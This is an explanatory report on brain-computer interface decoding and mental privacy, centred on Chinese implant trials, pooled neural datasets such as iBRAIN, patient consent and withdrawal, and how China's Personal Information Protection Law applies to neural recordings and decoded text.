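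*Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) describes how the method works. A language model converts the words of the stories into numbers that represent their meaning and context. The researchers then fit a statistical model that predicts the brain's response to any given words. To decode a new scan, the system generates possible word sequences and looks for those whose predicted response best matches the recorded one. The language model therefore supplies the wording, and the scan helps select among the possibilities.

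When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet," a decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." The output has the right topic but the wrong person, which would be a serious error for anyone trying to learn what the listener had done. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. Participants also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the output. This is evidence about imagination as well as hearing, but because there were only five possible answers, it is much weaker evidence that the method can recover an unknown thought.

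The participants could also stop the decoder from reproducing the story they were hearing by naming and imagining animals, or by telling themselves a different story. A decoder trained on one person did not work on another. In 2023, a person therefore had to cooperate for many hours before anyone could decode their scans, and had to keep cooperating during the decoding.

The training requirement has since become much weaker. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports that Tang and Huth can adapt an existing decoder to a new person with about an hour of scans recorded during silent films. In their 2024 tests on three people, a decoder adapted with 70 minutes of films, with no language in the new person's training data, scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance. One trained on ten hours of the person's own data scored 15.3.

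This creates a problem for consent. People who agree to watch cartoons in a scanner would not expect to be helping to build a language decoder, and Tang and Huth warn that the type of data collected can obscure what others can decode from it. Airhart reports that resistance still made the results unusable in 2025, but it has limits outside an experiment. People can resist only while they are being recorded, and someone who uses an implant for six hours a day cannot keep up a resistance technique such as naming animals the whole time.

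No Chinese implant works this way. An fMRI scanner covers the whole brain, while an implant covers a few square centimetres at most. But decoding may not require full coverage. NIH reports that the 2023 decoder beat chance by most measures with signals from only one of three language-processing regions. Electrodes in such a region might eventually pick up meaning, so a proposal to move an implant there should prompt a new privacy review.

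### Newer decoders inside and outside the skull

Decoding of attempted speech has improved quickly. In late 2025, Zhang and colleagues reduced the word error rate of a single-network decoder from 24.69 to 10.22 percent. *MAS-BIT* (2026) reports 6.9 percent on one standard set of recordings and between 3.6 and 3.9 percent on another. Those tests used stored recordings from two participants, and the software processed each sentence as a whole, which a live conversation would not allow.

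These gains could carry over to inner speech, since Zhang and colleagues found that what their network learned transferred to both attempted and imagined speech. But *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a March 2026 review, concluded that nobody had yet established reliable, unconstrained communication through imagined speech. In September, Myle reported in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the company had decoded imagined speech in one of its trials. Neuralink had not published peer-reviewed data, so the error rate is unknown.

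Electrodes on the surface of the brain, where NeuroXess places them, can also pick up imagined speech. *„Čtení myšlenek“?* (2026), from the Czech site Blog & Podcast by Pepik Hipik & Knižní kočka, describes a study of nine people having surgery for brain tumours. A decoder identified imagined syllables with a median accuracy of 80.4 percent, compared with 16.7 percent by chance, which implies six options. This is a second-hand account of a small study, but it gives reason to doubt that only electrodes inside the tissue can detect inner speech.

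Recordings made from outside the skull give much weaker results. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the scientists decoded sentences healthy volunteers had memorised and were typing, with 29 percent of characters wrong. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and requires a large scanner. The volunteers were also moving their fingers, so the result is weak evidence about whether MEG can reveal thoughts they kept to themselves. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used data from 723 people and found that decoding worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better when people were reading than when they were listening.

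EEG is the method closest to a consumer headset. Marquardt and colleagues, who work for the company nubrain, recorded one person for 49 hours with 19 scalp electrodes during silent reading. Their decoder ranked the correct word among its top ten candidates more often than chance, and it improved as they added data. However, silent reading is an easier test than inner speech alone. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) argues that it mixes inner speech with the brain's response to seeing the words. An earlier experiment that Marquardt and colleagues describe tested silent reading and inner speech separately, using only five words. Accuracy was 30 to 40 percent for silent reading and essentially at chance, 20 percent, for inner speech. On this evidence, a headset can't decode inner speech, though an implant in a speech area sometimes can.

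### Fatigue, choices and illness

A device can reveal something about a person without decoding any words. Sankaran and Chiong's *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* notes that neural devices on the market already estimate slow changes in whole-brain state, such as fatigue or focus. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* adds alertness and anxiety, and reports that companies sell headsets that score these states in real time. Scalp EEG can detect such states because they affect the combined activity of very large numbers of nerve cells.

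Neither article gives an error rate for these inferences, so a score for "anxiety" is hard to interpret. Even a fairly accurate test can mislead when a condition is uncommon. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 50 are depressed. Software that detects 80 percent of people with depression and correctly clears 80 percent of people without it would flag 40 of the 50 who are depressed and 190 of the 950 who are not. Only 17 percent of the people flagged would have depression. An employer or insurer who acted on the flag would be wrong about most of them, and all of them would have lost some privacy.

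Implants can pick up more specific information, depending on where they are placed. Scientific American describes experiments with electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in attention, reasoning and planning. While a BCI user played blackjack, some nerve cells responded to card values, some to the running total, and some to the decision whether to take another card. When another user, Nancy Smith, imagined playing a piano, her system detected the intention to press a key hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried. Users cannot withhold a decision if the software detects it before they are aware of making it.

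The motor cortex may hold similar information. The American company Synchron, whose implant lies in a blood vessel there, says it can detect an error signal just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. The company has not published the result, but if it is correct, even a device designed for simple commands records information beyond those commands.

Recordings can also reveal illness. The electrodes in the NeuroXess speech study were placed to locate the patient's seizures, so the same type of recording can be used to diagnose epilepsy and to train a speech decoder. The evidence that recordings can reveal psychiatric illness is less developed. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who is trying to track psychiatric symptoms, told Scientific American that she doesn't yet know whether these symptoms will show up across many brain regions or only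 in particular ones. She was also sceptical of predictions that BCIs will soon infer people's inner lives, because suitable training data are hard to obtain.

For most speech-implant users, the decoded text probably threatens privacy on these subjects more than any hidden signal does. If Lin tells her daughter that she feels hopeless or has stopped taking a drug, anyone with the text can read that. The signal matters more for a NEO user, who produces no text, and for states that a user has never mentioned to anyone.

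### Text the user never intended

Decoded text can also contain things the user never thought. This is easiest to see in systems that turn EEG into sentences. Developers have often tested them with "teacher forcing", which gives the system the correct previous word each time it predicts the next one. A language model can do well on that test without any brain signal. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that some systems scored about as well when researchers replaced the EEG with random noise.

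*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) found that one system, even without the hints of teacher forcing, wrote fluent sentences from pure noise, using the same templates as for real recordings. EEG does contain some information about language. *Brain-CLIPLM*, which decodes keywords and then has an LLM write a sentence around them, found sentence-specific information beyond what the language model supplied. But a reader cannot tell from a fluent sentence how much of it came from the brain.

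Implants record much stronger signals, but they can have the same problem. When Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to clear their minds, the decoder still produced an average of 5.8 words per trial for one and 4.6 for the other, compared with 22.3 and 9.3 when they were prompted to think about something verbal. Clearing one's mind is difficult, so some of the words decoded during those attempts may reflect real inner speech. But for the second participant, the decoder still produced about half as many words as when she was thinking in words.

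The formula for combining signal and language model shows how this happens. Suppose Lin tries to say *wǒ yào mài fáng*, "I want to sell the flat". With a different tone on the third syllable, *wǒ yào mǎi fáng* means "I want to buy a flat". For these two candidates, the formula becomes:

P(buy | signal) / P(sell | signal) = [P(signal | buy) / P(signal | sell)] × [P(buy) / P(sell)]

Assume that the language model considers "buy" ten times as likely as "sell" before any signal arrives. The numbers in the table are invented.

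| Recording | Fit to the signal | Final probability of "buy" | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Both fit equally well | 91% | "I want to buy a flat" |
| Weak signal | "Sell" fits 4 times better | 71% | "I want to buy a flat" |
| Clear signal | "Sell" fits 50 times better | 17% | "I want to sell the flat" |

With the weak signal, Lin's brain activity favours her intended meaning by four to one, but the screen shows the opposite. The signal has to favour "sell" by more than ten to one before it outweighs the language model. The sentence in the top row uses no information from her brain, yet it looks just as convincing.

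Now suppose Lin's family finds "I want to buy a flat" in the stored text. If the system shows that sentence 98 times in 100 when she means it and 60 times in 100 when she means "sell", the text is only 1.6 times as likely if she meant "buy" as if she meant "sell". A relative who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 62 percent sure that she wanted to buy. The text is weak evidence in a family discussion and far too weak to settle a contract or a court case.

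A chatbot that drafts replies is another source of words. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, told Scientific American that a chatbot involved in all of a person's communication would probably influence what that person says. Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, said users trade some control for speed. An archive of such messages would need to show which words the user produced, which the language model corrected and which a chatbot suggested.

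A hospital can check for misattributed text by running the decoder on random noise and on recordings of the patient at rest, then counting the sentences that appear. For an important message, it can compare the decoder's scores with and without the language model and ask the patient to confirm the sentence. Confirmation at the time also reduces the need to store rejected candidate sentences in case of a later dispute.

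### Risk by electrode position and number

*Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, a commentary on an article by Sankaran and Chiong, explains their proposal to judge speech decoders by the type of signal they use. Decoding signals for moving the mouth and tongue poses a fairly modest surveillance risk, because they accompany a deliberate attempt to speak. The risk is much greater with signals for meaning, which are active whether or not a person wants to communicate. This is a sensible starting point, but Kunz and colleagues found that the motor cortex also represents imagined, heard and silently read words. Placing electrodes in an area associated with speaking therefore lowers the risk without removing it, and the remaining risk depends largely on whether the decoder has learned to ignore inner speech.

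The table ranks the Chinese implants from highest to lowest risk to mental privacy, on the evidence available in December 2026.

| Electrodes | Example | What such recordings can reveal | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds in the tissue of speech areas | Li's two StairMed implants | Attempted speech and deliberate inner speech; in the American trial, also traces of counting and heard or read words | How much spontaneous thought leaks in daily use |
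| Hundreds on the surface of speech areas | NeuroXess speech trial | Spoken syllables; imagined syllables from a small set in another study | Whether imagined sentences are decodable |
| Outside the dura, with some speech signal | Beinao-1 speech test | A limited set of attempted words, with 52 percent accuracy | Whether any inner speech is detectable |
| Eight outside the dura, near the hand area | NEO | Attempts to grasp, and when and how often they occur | Whether fatigue or illness is detectable |

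The top and bottom rows differ partly in the amount of information involved. Sankaran and Chiong stress that speech carries far more information per second than earlier BCIs could decode. If NEO made one yes-or-no decision about grasping every second, its output would contain at most 60 bits a minute. Li's 110 characters a minute, drawn from about 3,500 common characters, could contain up to about 1,300 bits. Both figures are upper limits, and the content of the output matters more than the number of bits, since a minute of grasping reveals very little about a person's opinions.

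NEO's position is also reassuring. One of the American participants had 128 electrodes, in two arrays, in the hand area of her motor cortex. Kunz and colleagues could not distinguish any of the seven words in those recordings, whether she tried to say them, imagined them, heard them or read them. NEO's eight sensors receive a much blurrier signal, so they are very unlikely to pick up inner speech. Researchers have decoded handwriting from other implants, but that depends on the user trying to write.

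Over months, NEO's recordings could still show how often a patient exercises and whether their attempts to grasp are becoming stronger or weaker, which might interest an insurer. The recordings may also show drowsiness, since scalp electrodes can detect it through the skull, but no test of NEO has established this.

The number of electrodes matters most when they cover more than one area. On the motor strip, the area for the face and mouth lies just below the area for the hand. The electrode sheet in the NeuroXess speech study would be about 4.5 cm wide if it was square. If the company used the same sheet for its hand-movement product, some electrodes could lie over the mouth area and record speech signals that the product doesn't need. A patient can ask the surgeon for a map of the electrode positions and ask the maker to switch off the channels it doesn't need for hand movement, or at least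 not store their data.

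## Finding out who holds the data and what the patient agreed to

A maker can stop storing data from channels that its product doesn't need, but the hospital or a research partner may already have copies. Lin has to know who has her neural data and what she signed before she can object to any use of it.

### Holding, access, control and ownership

A party holds Lin's recordings if it has a copy on a machine it runs. It has access if it can read or analyse them, which it may do remotely without keeping a copy. It has legal control if it has the authority to decide why and how anyone uses them. Ownership is a claim to the recordings as property, which would let the owner sell them or exclude others.

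In a trial, the hospital might hold Lin's raw signals, an engineer at the company that made the implant might have access through a maintenance account, and the trial's sponsor might control which analyses go ahead. Lin could have a good claim to own the data and still be unable to open any of the files.

China has not yet settled who owns pooled recordings. Wang (2026) reports in *China to build national BCI data center to speed up innovation* that preparations for a national BCI data centre began in Shanghai on December 5, and that one of the centre's four main tasks is to clarify the rules on data ownership. Until those rules exist, it is more useful to ask who can access and control the recordings, because a hospital can check this in its user accounts and contracts.

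The table covers a speech implant like Lin's. It shows what each party would plausibly need, not the documented practice of any company.

| Party | What it needs | What goes beyond that need |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her decoded text, and a usable copy of her recordings if she changes doctor or maker | Passing on recordings of visitors' voices without asking them |
| Hospital | Medical records and recordings for treatment and follow-up | Research unrelated to her care |
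| Manufacturer | Fault logs, and recordings to tune her decoder | Developing other products |
| Research institute | The recordings named in the study plan | New studies after the trial |
| Model provider | Decoded text that needs correction or a reply | Keeping conversations to train its own model |
| Insurer | Proof of the diagnosis, the operation and its cost, perhaps scores of hand function | Raw signals and decoded text |

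One organisation can have several of these roles. Huashan Hospital led the NEO trial, performed the first commercial implantation and runs a large pool of brain recordings. NEO's manufacturer, Neuracle, also makes EEG equipment for research and for conditions such as epilepsy, according to Huld in *China’s Brain-Computer Interface Industry*. NEO recordings might help the company improve that equipment. NEO's clinical management software probably stores names and treatment records, which decoding does not require. A patient can ask about the stored records and any use of recordings for other products, though neither is evidence of misuse.

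Some users have much more control over their data. Jiefang Daily's *浦江创新论坛脑机接口大会开幕* (2026) describes Wang Ning, a man from Shenzhen who was paralysed twice by a spinal tumour. He taught himself to program and built a wheelchair that he steers with a headset. It also detects changes in his mood and records which stretches of road are bumpy. Because he builds the system himself, he can decide what it keeps, which someone with a sealed implant and a company's software can't do.

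### The recordings in iBRAIN

Huashan's data pool is iBRAIN, a cross-hospital dataset that the hospital's partner companies can use to train models. Science and Technology Daily's *脑机接口中文解码实现临床突破* (2025) reports that Huashan set up the alliance behind iBRAIN with more than ten leading neurosurgery hospitals and support from Shanghai's science and technology commission. Wang reports that 19 hospitals were sharing and analysing data through it by December 2026, using common collection methods.

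iBRAIN holds recordings from electrodes inside the skull. Such recordings usually come from people awaiting epilepsy surgery, as do those on a similar European platform that EBRAINS's *Human Intracerebral EEG Platform (HIP)* describes. Most of the people in iBRAIN have therefore probably never used a BCI outside a study, if at all. Science and Technology Daily calls the amount of data vast but gives no number of patients or hours.

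The newspaper also reports results from a model that the start-up INSIDE trained on this kind of data. In July 2025, surgeons at Huashan placed eight to ten electrodes deep in the brain of a patient with epilepsy. The patient read 54 characters aloud, and training took 100 minutes. The model identified ten opening consonants with over 83 percent accuracy and 15 syllable endings with over 84 percent. The 83 percent that Xinhua reported therefore refers to choosing among ten consonants, not 400 syllables. If errors in the two parts were independent, the model would get both right about 70 percent of the time, before considering tone.

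One hundred minutes is a small burden compared with the nine hours of recordings in the NeuroXess study. If other people's recordings made the shorter time possible, pooling benefits new patients. The newspaper credits iBRAIN with the breakthrough but reports no comparison with a model trained without the pooled recordings.

The possible uses go beyond speech. The alliance wants to make iBRAIN an open platform for the whole field. Science and Technology Daily mentions research on how the brain encodes movement and emotion, and perhaps what it does during artistic creation. Huashan was due to present the dataset at a conference for outside developers in December 2025, according to *2025脑机接口大会将在沪举行* (王, 2025). A person who agreed to help restore speech might not expect a company to use the same recording to study their emotions.

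None of these reports describes what the patients agreed to. They may have signed a form that named iBRAIN and its partner companies, in which case they could have refused to help companies. They may instead have given broad permission for future research. A hospital may also have removed the names from older recordings and reused them with an ethics committee's approval, and those patients may not know that their recordings are in the pooled data. Someone treated at one of the 19 hospitals can ask which of these applied to them and request a copy of anything they signed.

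Chen, Wang and Yue (2026), in *iBrain*, describe a similarly named but unrelated project to the hospital pool, an AI model from the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, the institute behind Beinao-1. They trained the model on more than 7,000 hours of existing recordings, some of them from animals. The human recordings came from two collections that other researchers had already published, so those patients' data helped build a model at an institute they may never have heard of.

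### Plans for larger pools

iBRAIN may become the pattern for the whole country. Li Chengyu, chief scientist at the Lingang Laboratory, which leads the planned national data centre, told Shanghai Securities News, in *事关脑机接口 这一国家级数据中心启动筹建* (2026), that its approach could spread nationwide. The centre has 11 founding partners, including Huashan Hospital, a BCI research institute in Jiangsu and the administration of a development zone in Jiangxi. It will have a central platform, two further platforms in Shanghai and Beijing, and a network of "trusted data space" nodes. It also plans to train foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

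The centre still has to set up its ownership rules and ethics framework. A consent form signed in 2026 can't describe rules that nobody has written yet, so a patient who signs now can ask for a clause that keeps her recordings out of any new data pool until she has seen its rules and agreed to them.

Another project began in October at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, which plans a national dataset for 2027 covering ten areas of disease, from stroke and epilepsy to speech disorders, at a cost of more than 100 million yuan. China Science Daily's *国家脑机接口高质量数据集建设项目启动在同济医院举行* (2026) reports that the dataset will combine clinical data from companies as well as hospitals. A manufacturer's archive could therefore become part of a shared resource. The article describes the planned circulation of data as "secure and controllable" but does not explain how patients will give or refuse permission.

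Both the national centre and its supporters emphasise technology that lets companies use recordings without receiving them. *TrustBCI* (Yang, Wang and Li, 2026) describes how this could work in a prototype data exchange from Tsinghua University. In federated training, for example, each hospital trains a model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model. This is safer than sending raw files to every company. But a hospital could truthfully promise Lin that her recordings will never leave the building while companies receive a model trained on them, so she needs a separate answer about whether they will be used for training.

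The prototype also includes a tool that suggests a fee for data, based on factors such as signal type, recording length and label quality. Contributors earn rewards when others use their datasets, and in the demonstration the first upload earns computing vouchers worth a simulated 200 credits. Yang and colleagues define three roles: the platform, the contributors who supply datasets and the consumers who pay to use them. The patient has none of these roles unless she somehow supplies her own dataset, and the description includes no step for her to consent, withdraw or receive a share. The operators of a working exchange could add those steps, and should do so before hospitals start earning money from the recordings.

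### What a consent form should answer

The document to check depends on how the patient got the implant. For participants in the Beinao-1, NeuroXess or StairMed trials, it is the consent form that the hospital's ethics committee approved, along with any later version. A NEO buyer agrees to surgery and may separately accept terms for the software. The privacy policy on a maker's website may cover only visitors to the site. A public trial registration can confirm who runs a study and why, but it does not replace the form the patient signed.

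All the wording in this table is invented. The middle column shows typical vague terms, and the right-hand column shows terms a patient can check.

| Subject | Wording that leaves the matter open | Wording a patient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | "Research and product improvement" | "Tuning your decoder and studying speech in ALS. Any other study needs a new signature." |
| Training | "We may analyse your data with AI." | "We train only your own decoder unless you tick the box for shared models." |
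| Sharing | "With trusted partners" | A list of recipients, and whether each gets raw signals, features or text |
| Storage period | "As long as necessary" | "Raw signals for 90 days and features for two years. We do not keep your text." |
| Withdrawal | "You may withdraw at any time." | What happens to stored files, shared copies and trained models, and by what date |
| Company failure | Nothing | Who will maintain the implant, who receives the data and whether the decoder works offline |

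The purpose should also cover recordings made while a patient is not doing anything for the study. *Du-IN* (2024), a speech-decoding study of 12 Chinese patients, collected 15 hours of recordings from each. The patients spent only three of those hours on the reading task, but the team trained its model on all 15. This makes technical sense because a model can learn general patterns from unlabeled brain activity. Still, a patient who signed up to read words aloud might be surprised that four-fifths of the recordings came from outside that task.

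Research papers usually give only a brief account of consent. *SACM* (2025), a study at Tongji Hospital, reports the ethics committee's approval and written informed consent from all eight epilepsy patients. It also offers the dataset to others on request. This is good evidence that the patients signed something before the study, but it does not show whether they agreed to let the hospital share their recordings with a company that requests them.

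Poor privacy terms are common in the consumer market. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, an American advocacy group, reviewed the published policies of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers and concluded that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. This shows why the existence of a privacy policy is not enough. But the review is more than two years old, covered products such as headsets, and examined documents rather than what companies actually did with the data, so it cannot show what Neuracle or NeuroXess does with an implant user's recordings.

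If the company fails, Lin can't simply switch to another product. Fox News warned that a maker could move on to its next launch and leave people with an outdated implant. A buyer of the failed company may also want its recordings, which adds a privacy risk. If Lin's decoder runs on the company's server, she could lose her speech on the day it shuts down. If it runs on her bedside computer, it may work for years, but nobody will fix its security flaws. The form should name an organisation that will take over running the server and fixing security flaws, and the hospital should test whether it can export her decoder and recordings in a form that another maker could use.

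### Withdrawing after the data have spread

If Lin withdraws, the hospital can stop recording at once and delete the files on its own server. It has less power over copies elsewhere. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists four publicly available sets of recordings from inside the skull that involve Mandarin, with 19 participants in total. Twelve of them are in the set from *Du-IN*. If one of those 12 withdrew, the website could take the recording down, but the copies on other people's computers would remain.

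A model that has already learned from Lin's recordings is harder to correct. Training looks for the parameter values, *w*, that make the total error as small as possible:

w* = the w that minimises [error on Lin's data + error on everyone else's data]

Deleting Lin's files removes the first term from future training but leaves the existing w* unchanged. The developer can't subtract her contribution from a neural network, as they could from a simple average, because each training step starts from values that earlier recordings have already altered.

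How hard it is to retrain a model without one patient's data depends on the model. Chen and colleagues went through their 7,000 hours of recordings 30 times on eight graphics processors. If the patient had contributed 15 hours, as in *Du-IN*, she would account for about 0.2 percent of the data. Repeating the whole run without her recordings would be expensive and inconvenient, but a research group could do it, so a developer with a model of that size should not describe removal as impossible. Replacing the versions adapted from the model would be harder. Chen and colleagues adapted all of the model's parameters to each new task, so every adapted version would also need replacing, including any that other companies had made.

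A developer can instead limit each person's influence in advance. Yang and colleagues use a method called differential privacy when their platform generates artificial data that resemble the real recordings. The method adds random noise so that, for any possible result:

P(result | Lin included) ≤ e^ε × P(result | Lin left out)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped, so a small ε means that the result would be almost as likely if Lin had never taken part. The platform's "high" privacy setting uses an ε of 0.5, which allows the probability to change by a factor of at most 1.6. The "medium" setting, with an ε of 2, allows a factor of 7.4, and the "low" setting, with an ε of 5, allows 148. Lin would have little reason to worry about existing artificial data at the high setting, but the guarantee at the low setting is too weak to replace a right to withdraw.

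She would also have to ask what counts as one contribution. If the software protects each one-second segment separately, the limit for all her recordings is much weaker, because the ε values for the segments add up, and fifteen hours contain 54,000 segments.

Removing names can also make it hard to act on a patient's withdrawal. The Tsinghua platform includes a tool that removes patient and device identifiers before a hospital uploads its data. This makes it harder for a stranger to recognise Lin, but if nobody keeps a link between her and the recordings, nobody can find them when she withdraws. The hospital needs to give her recordings a code and keep the list matching codes to patients separate from the shared pool.

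Withdrawal works best before a patient's recordings enter a shared dataset or are used to train a model. A hospital could hold new recordings back for, say, 30 days before sharing them, and tell patients the date of the next training run. An honest consent form would state that after that date the hospital can delete the files but may be unable to change models that others have already built. Lin should know about this practical limit before she signs, whatever deletion rights Chinese law gives her.

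### Refusing when the implant is your voice

Xu, the first commercial NEO patient, had the operation although his family at first objected to the surgical risk. Jiefang Daily reports that he told them he had nothing left to lose in his condition. He was talking about surgery, not data, but a person who sees the choice that way is unlikely to refuse an implant over a data-sharing clause.

The pressure can grow after the operation. Suppose the maker changes its terms a year later and asks Lin to allow training on her decoded text. If refusing means the software stops working, she would have to choose between her privacy and talking to her daughter. Rejecting the new terms would be harder for her than for a healthy customer who can delete an app, because she would need another operation to remove the implant and would have no equivalent replacement.

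She might also have to answer through the device. In Mandarin, *tóngyì* means "agree" and *bù tóngyì* means "disagree", so if the decoder misses *bù*, it turns a refusal into consent. The hospital should ask her in a way that doesn't rely on the implant, such as having her look at a card marked "yes" or one marked "no". It should then ask again with the question reversed. Someone with no stake in the answer should be in the room, since a hospital like Huashan may both treat her and run the dataset.

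Implant users are so few that each one matters to developers. With 14 commercial NEO patients, one refusal would remove about 7 percent of that group's data. Cong Caibu, the founder of a BCI company, told Wang that existing Chinese university datasets typically cover only dozens to hundreds of people. According to China Science Daily, a general-purpose model needs more than 10,000 hours of recordings from many hospitals. This shortage is a good reason to ask patients for help, and many may want to give it so that the next person with ALS can speak sooner, but it is also a reason to be careful about who asks them.

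The World Robot Conference's *脑机大模型数据挑战赛项* (2026), a contest for wearable devices, scores teams partly on how much valid EEG they collect from volunteers, and the organisers plan to turn the results into an open dataset. The rules require informed consent and anonymisation, but a recruiter whose ranking improves with each extra volunteer has little reason to dwell on the drawbacks of taking part. The same would apply to a surgeon whose department gained funding or authorship for each recording.

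A hospital can make refusal realistic by separating the data uses the implant requires from those developers would like. Lin's decoder has to learn from her own recordings, so she can't refuse that and still use it. She can refuse to let her recordings be used in shared models, given to other companies or added to open datasets without losing any function. Refusal is realistic only if a patient who ticks "no" to all of these optional uses gets the same device, updates and appointments as one who ticks "yes".

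### Are people in China more willing to share?

Chinese researchers' accounts of brain data give little support to the common claim that Chinese developers have an advantage because people in China share data more willingly. China Science Daily describes hospitals and research teams that do not share with one another, use incompatible formats and have "algorithms but no data". *人口神经科学数据共享* (Jiang, Gao and Zhou, 2024), a review of data sharing in population neuroscience, lists privacy, ethics and a lack of rewards for researchers who share among the main obstacles.

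Those obstacles mostly concern institutions, so they don't show what patients want. A hospital may keep recordings to itself even if every patient would share them, or join a pool even if many would object. The growth of iBRAIN to 19 hospitals is therefore evidence that hospitals have become more willing to cooperate, but not that patients want their recordings shared.

Consent rates from studies are also a poor measure of willingness to share neural data. All eight patients in the Tongji study agreed in writing, but a study can include only people who agree, so the rate would be 100 percent in any country. A useful figure would also count those who refused. Even then, people who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons may answer differently from the general public, and a patient may agree to share data with her surgeon but not with an insurer.

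A fair comparison would require asking similar patients in China and elsewhere the same questions. These would need to cover raw signals and decoded text separately, and do the same for hospitals, manufacturers, AI companies and insurers. Patients would also need to know that they could refuse without penalty. Even if Chinese patients proved more willing on average, a hospital would still have to ask Lin what she wants.

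## Applying China's personal data law

If a hospital or company ignores what Lin wants, she can turn to the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021. The law doesn't mention brains or neural data, but it covers most of what her implant produces because it applies to almost any recorded information about an identifiable person. It also has stricter rules for health information. It protects her least after someone has anonymized her recordings or used them to train a shared model.

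Most duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use the data, called the "personal information handler" in Creemers and Webster's (2021) translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. If the hospital and the implant's maker decide together, both are handlers, and Article 20 lets Lin make her demands to either, whatever they have agreed between themselves. A company that only carries out a handler's instructions, such as a cloud provider storing files, is an "entrusted person" and may not use the data for its own purposes.

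### Whether neural data are sensitive

Article 4 defines personal information as recorded information of any kind that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The raw signals, features and decoded text in Lin's file all fit this definition. They still fit if the hospital replaces her name with a code but keeps the list linking codes to patients. Article 73 calls this de-identification, and the law still applies to de-identified data. A recording that picks up a visitor's voice may also be the visitor's personal information, so Lin's signature alone may not cover it.

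Article 28 sets stricter rules for sensitive personal information, whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. It lists biometric and health information as examples. Lin's raw signals come from an implant that treats an effect of ALS, so they almost certainly count as health information. Her decoded text ranges from harmless noodle orders to revealing sentences about stopping a drug. Since nobody is likely to sort a year of conversation line by line, it is safest for the hospital to treat the whole archive as sensitive.

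A national standard, GB/T 45574-2025, supports that approach. It builds on a national standards committee's September 2024 guidelines, which Mayer Brown's *PRC Guidelines on Identifying Sensitive Personal Information* (2024) describes. According to DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025), whether information is sensitive depends on the risk of harm, even if it is on the standard's list of examples, and ordinary items can become sensitive when combined. Lin's case therefore doesn't depend on whether the list includes neural data. The standard also recommends encryption, separate storage and monthly checks of access logs. But Morgan Lewis' *China’s New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) notes that it is voluntary, and DLA Piper was unsure how far regulators and courts would rely on it.

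Consumer devices are harder to classify. Wang Yuan (2022), in *敏感个人信息的概念界定与要素判断*, criticised Article 28 as vague and warned that it may leave out new kinds of sensitive information created by technology. Wang proposed weighing five factors: the person, the handler, any third parties, the nature of the information and the purpose of using it. Under this test, a headset's fatigue score might be sensitive when an employer receives it but not when it appears only in the wearer's own game. Implant patients have less need for such flexibility because their recordings come from medical care.

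The table applies Articles 4, 28 and 73 to Lin's data. The entries are interpretations of the law's text, not court rulings.

| Data | Personal information? | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals and features, under her name or a code | Yes | Yes, as health information |
| Decoded text | Yes | Some of it clearly, and probably the archive as a whole |
| Decoder trained only on Lin | Probably, since it comes from her recordings and belongs to her file | Probably |
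| Model trained on many patients | Unclear | Only if it counts as personal information |
| Truly anonymous recordings | No | No |

### Consent and the other legal grounds

Consent is only one of seven grounds on which Article 13 allows a handler to use personal information. Three of the others could matter to Lin. The maker can use what it needs to fulfil a contract with her, which would cover running her decoder. The hospital can keep records that other laws require, and it can use her data to protect her life in an emergency. The remaining grounds cover news reporting, information already public, and uses permitted by other laws and administrative regulations.

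Research and product development are not on the list. A hospital that wants to put Lin's recordings into a shared model will therefore normally need her consent, unless another law or regulation makes an exception.

Article 29 requires "separate consent" for sensitive information, but it is disputable whether this applies when a maker relies on its contract with Lin. Under Article 13, a handler relying on one of the six grounds other than consent does not need the consent that "other relevant provisions" require. On one reading, this means the maker needs no separate consent. The opposing argument is that Article 29 exists to give sensitive information extra protection, which would mean little if a contract could remove it. The wording of Article 13 favours the maker, so Lin should check what her contract describes as part of the service. If it includes "improving our models", the maker may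 be trying to avoid asking for her consent to training, though it would still have to show that the training was necessary to fulfil the contract.

When a handler relies on consent, Article 14 requires it to be informed, voluntary and explicit, and the handler must ask again if the purpose changes. Article 17 requires the handler to state its name, its purposes and methods, the kinds of data and how long it will keep them. For sensitive information, Article 30 also requires the handler to explain why the use is necessary and how it affects the person. DLA Piper reports that the national standard recommends a separate consent for each purpose. Lin would then make one decision about tuning her decoder and another about training a shared model.

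If the hospital passes a patient's recordings to another handler, Article 23 requires it to tell the patient the recipient's name and contact details, the purpose, the method and the kinds of data, and to get the patient's separate consent. A consent form that mentions only "trusted partners" does not meet that rule, and one that says data will be kept "as long as necessary" may not satisfy Article 17.

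The legal role of the chatbot and correction model providers depends on what they do with her text. A provider that corrects a sentence on the hospital's instructions and then deletes it is an entrusted person. Article 21 requires the hospital to supervise the provider and to have a contract with it that sets the purpose, time limit and protective measures. If the provider also trains its own model on the sentence, it has chosen its own purpose and looks more like a second handler, in which case the consent rule of Article 23 applies.

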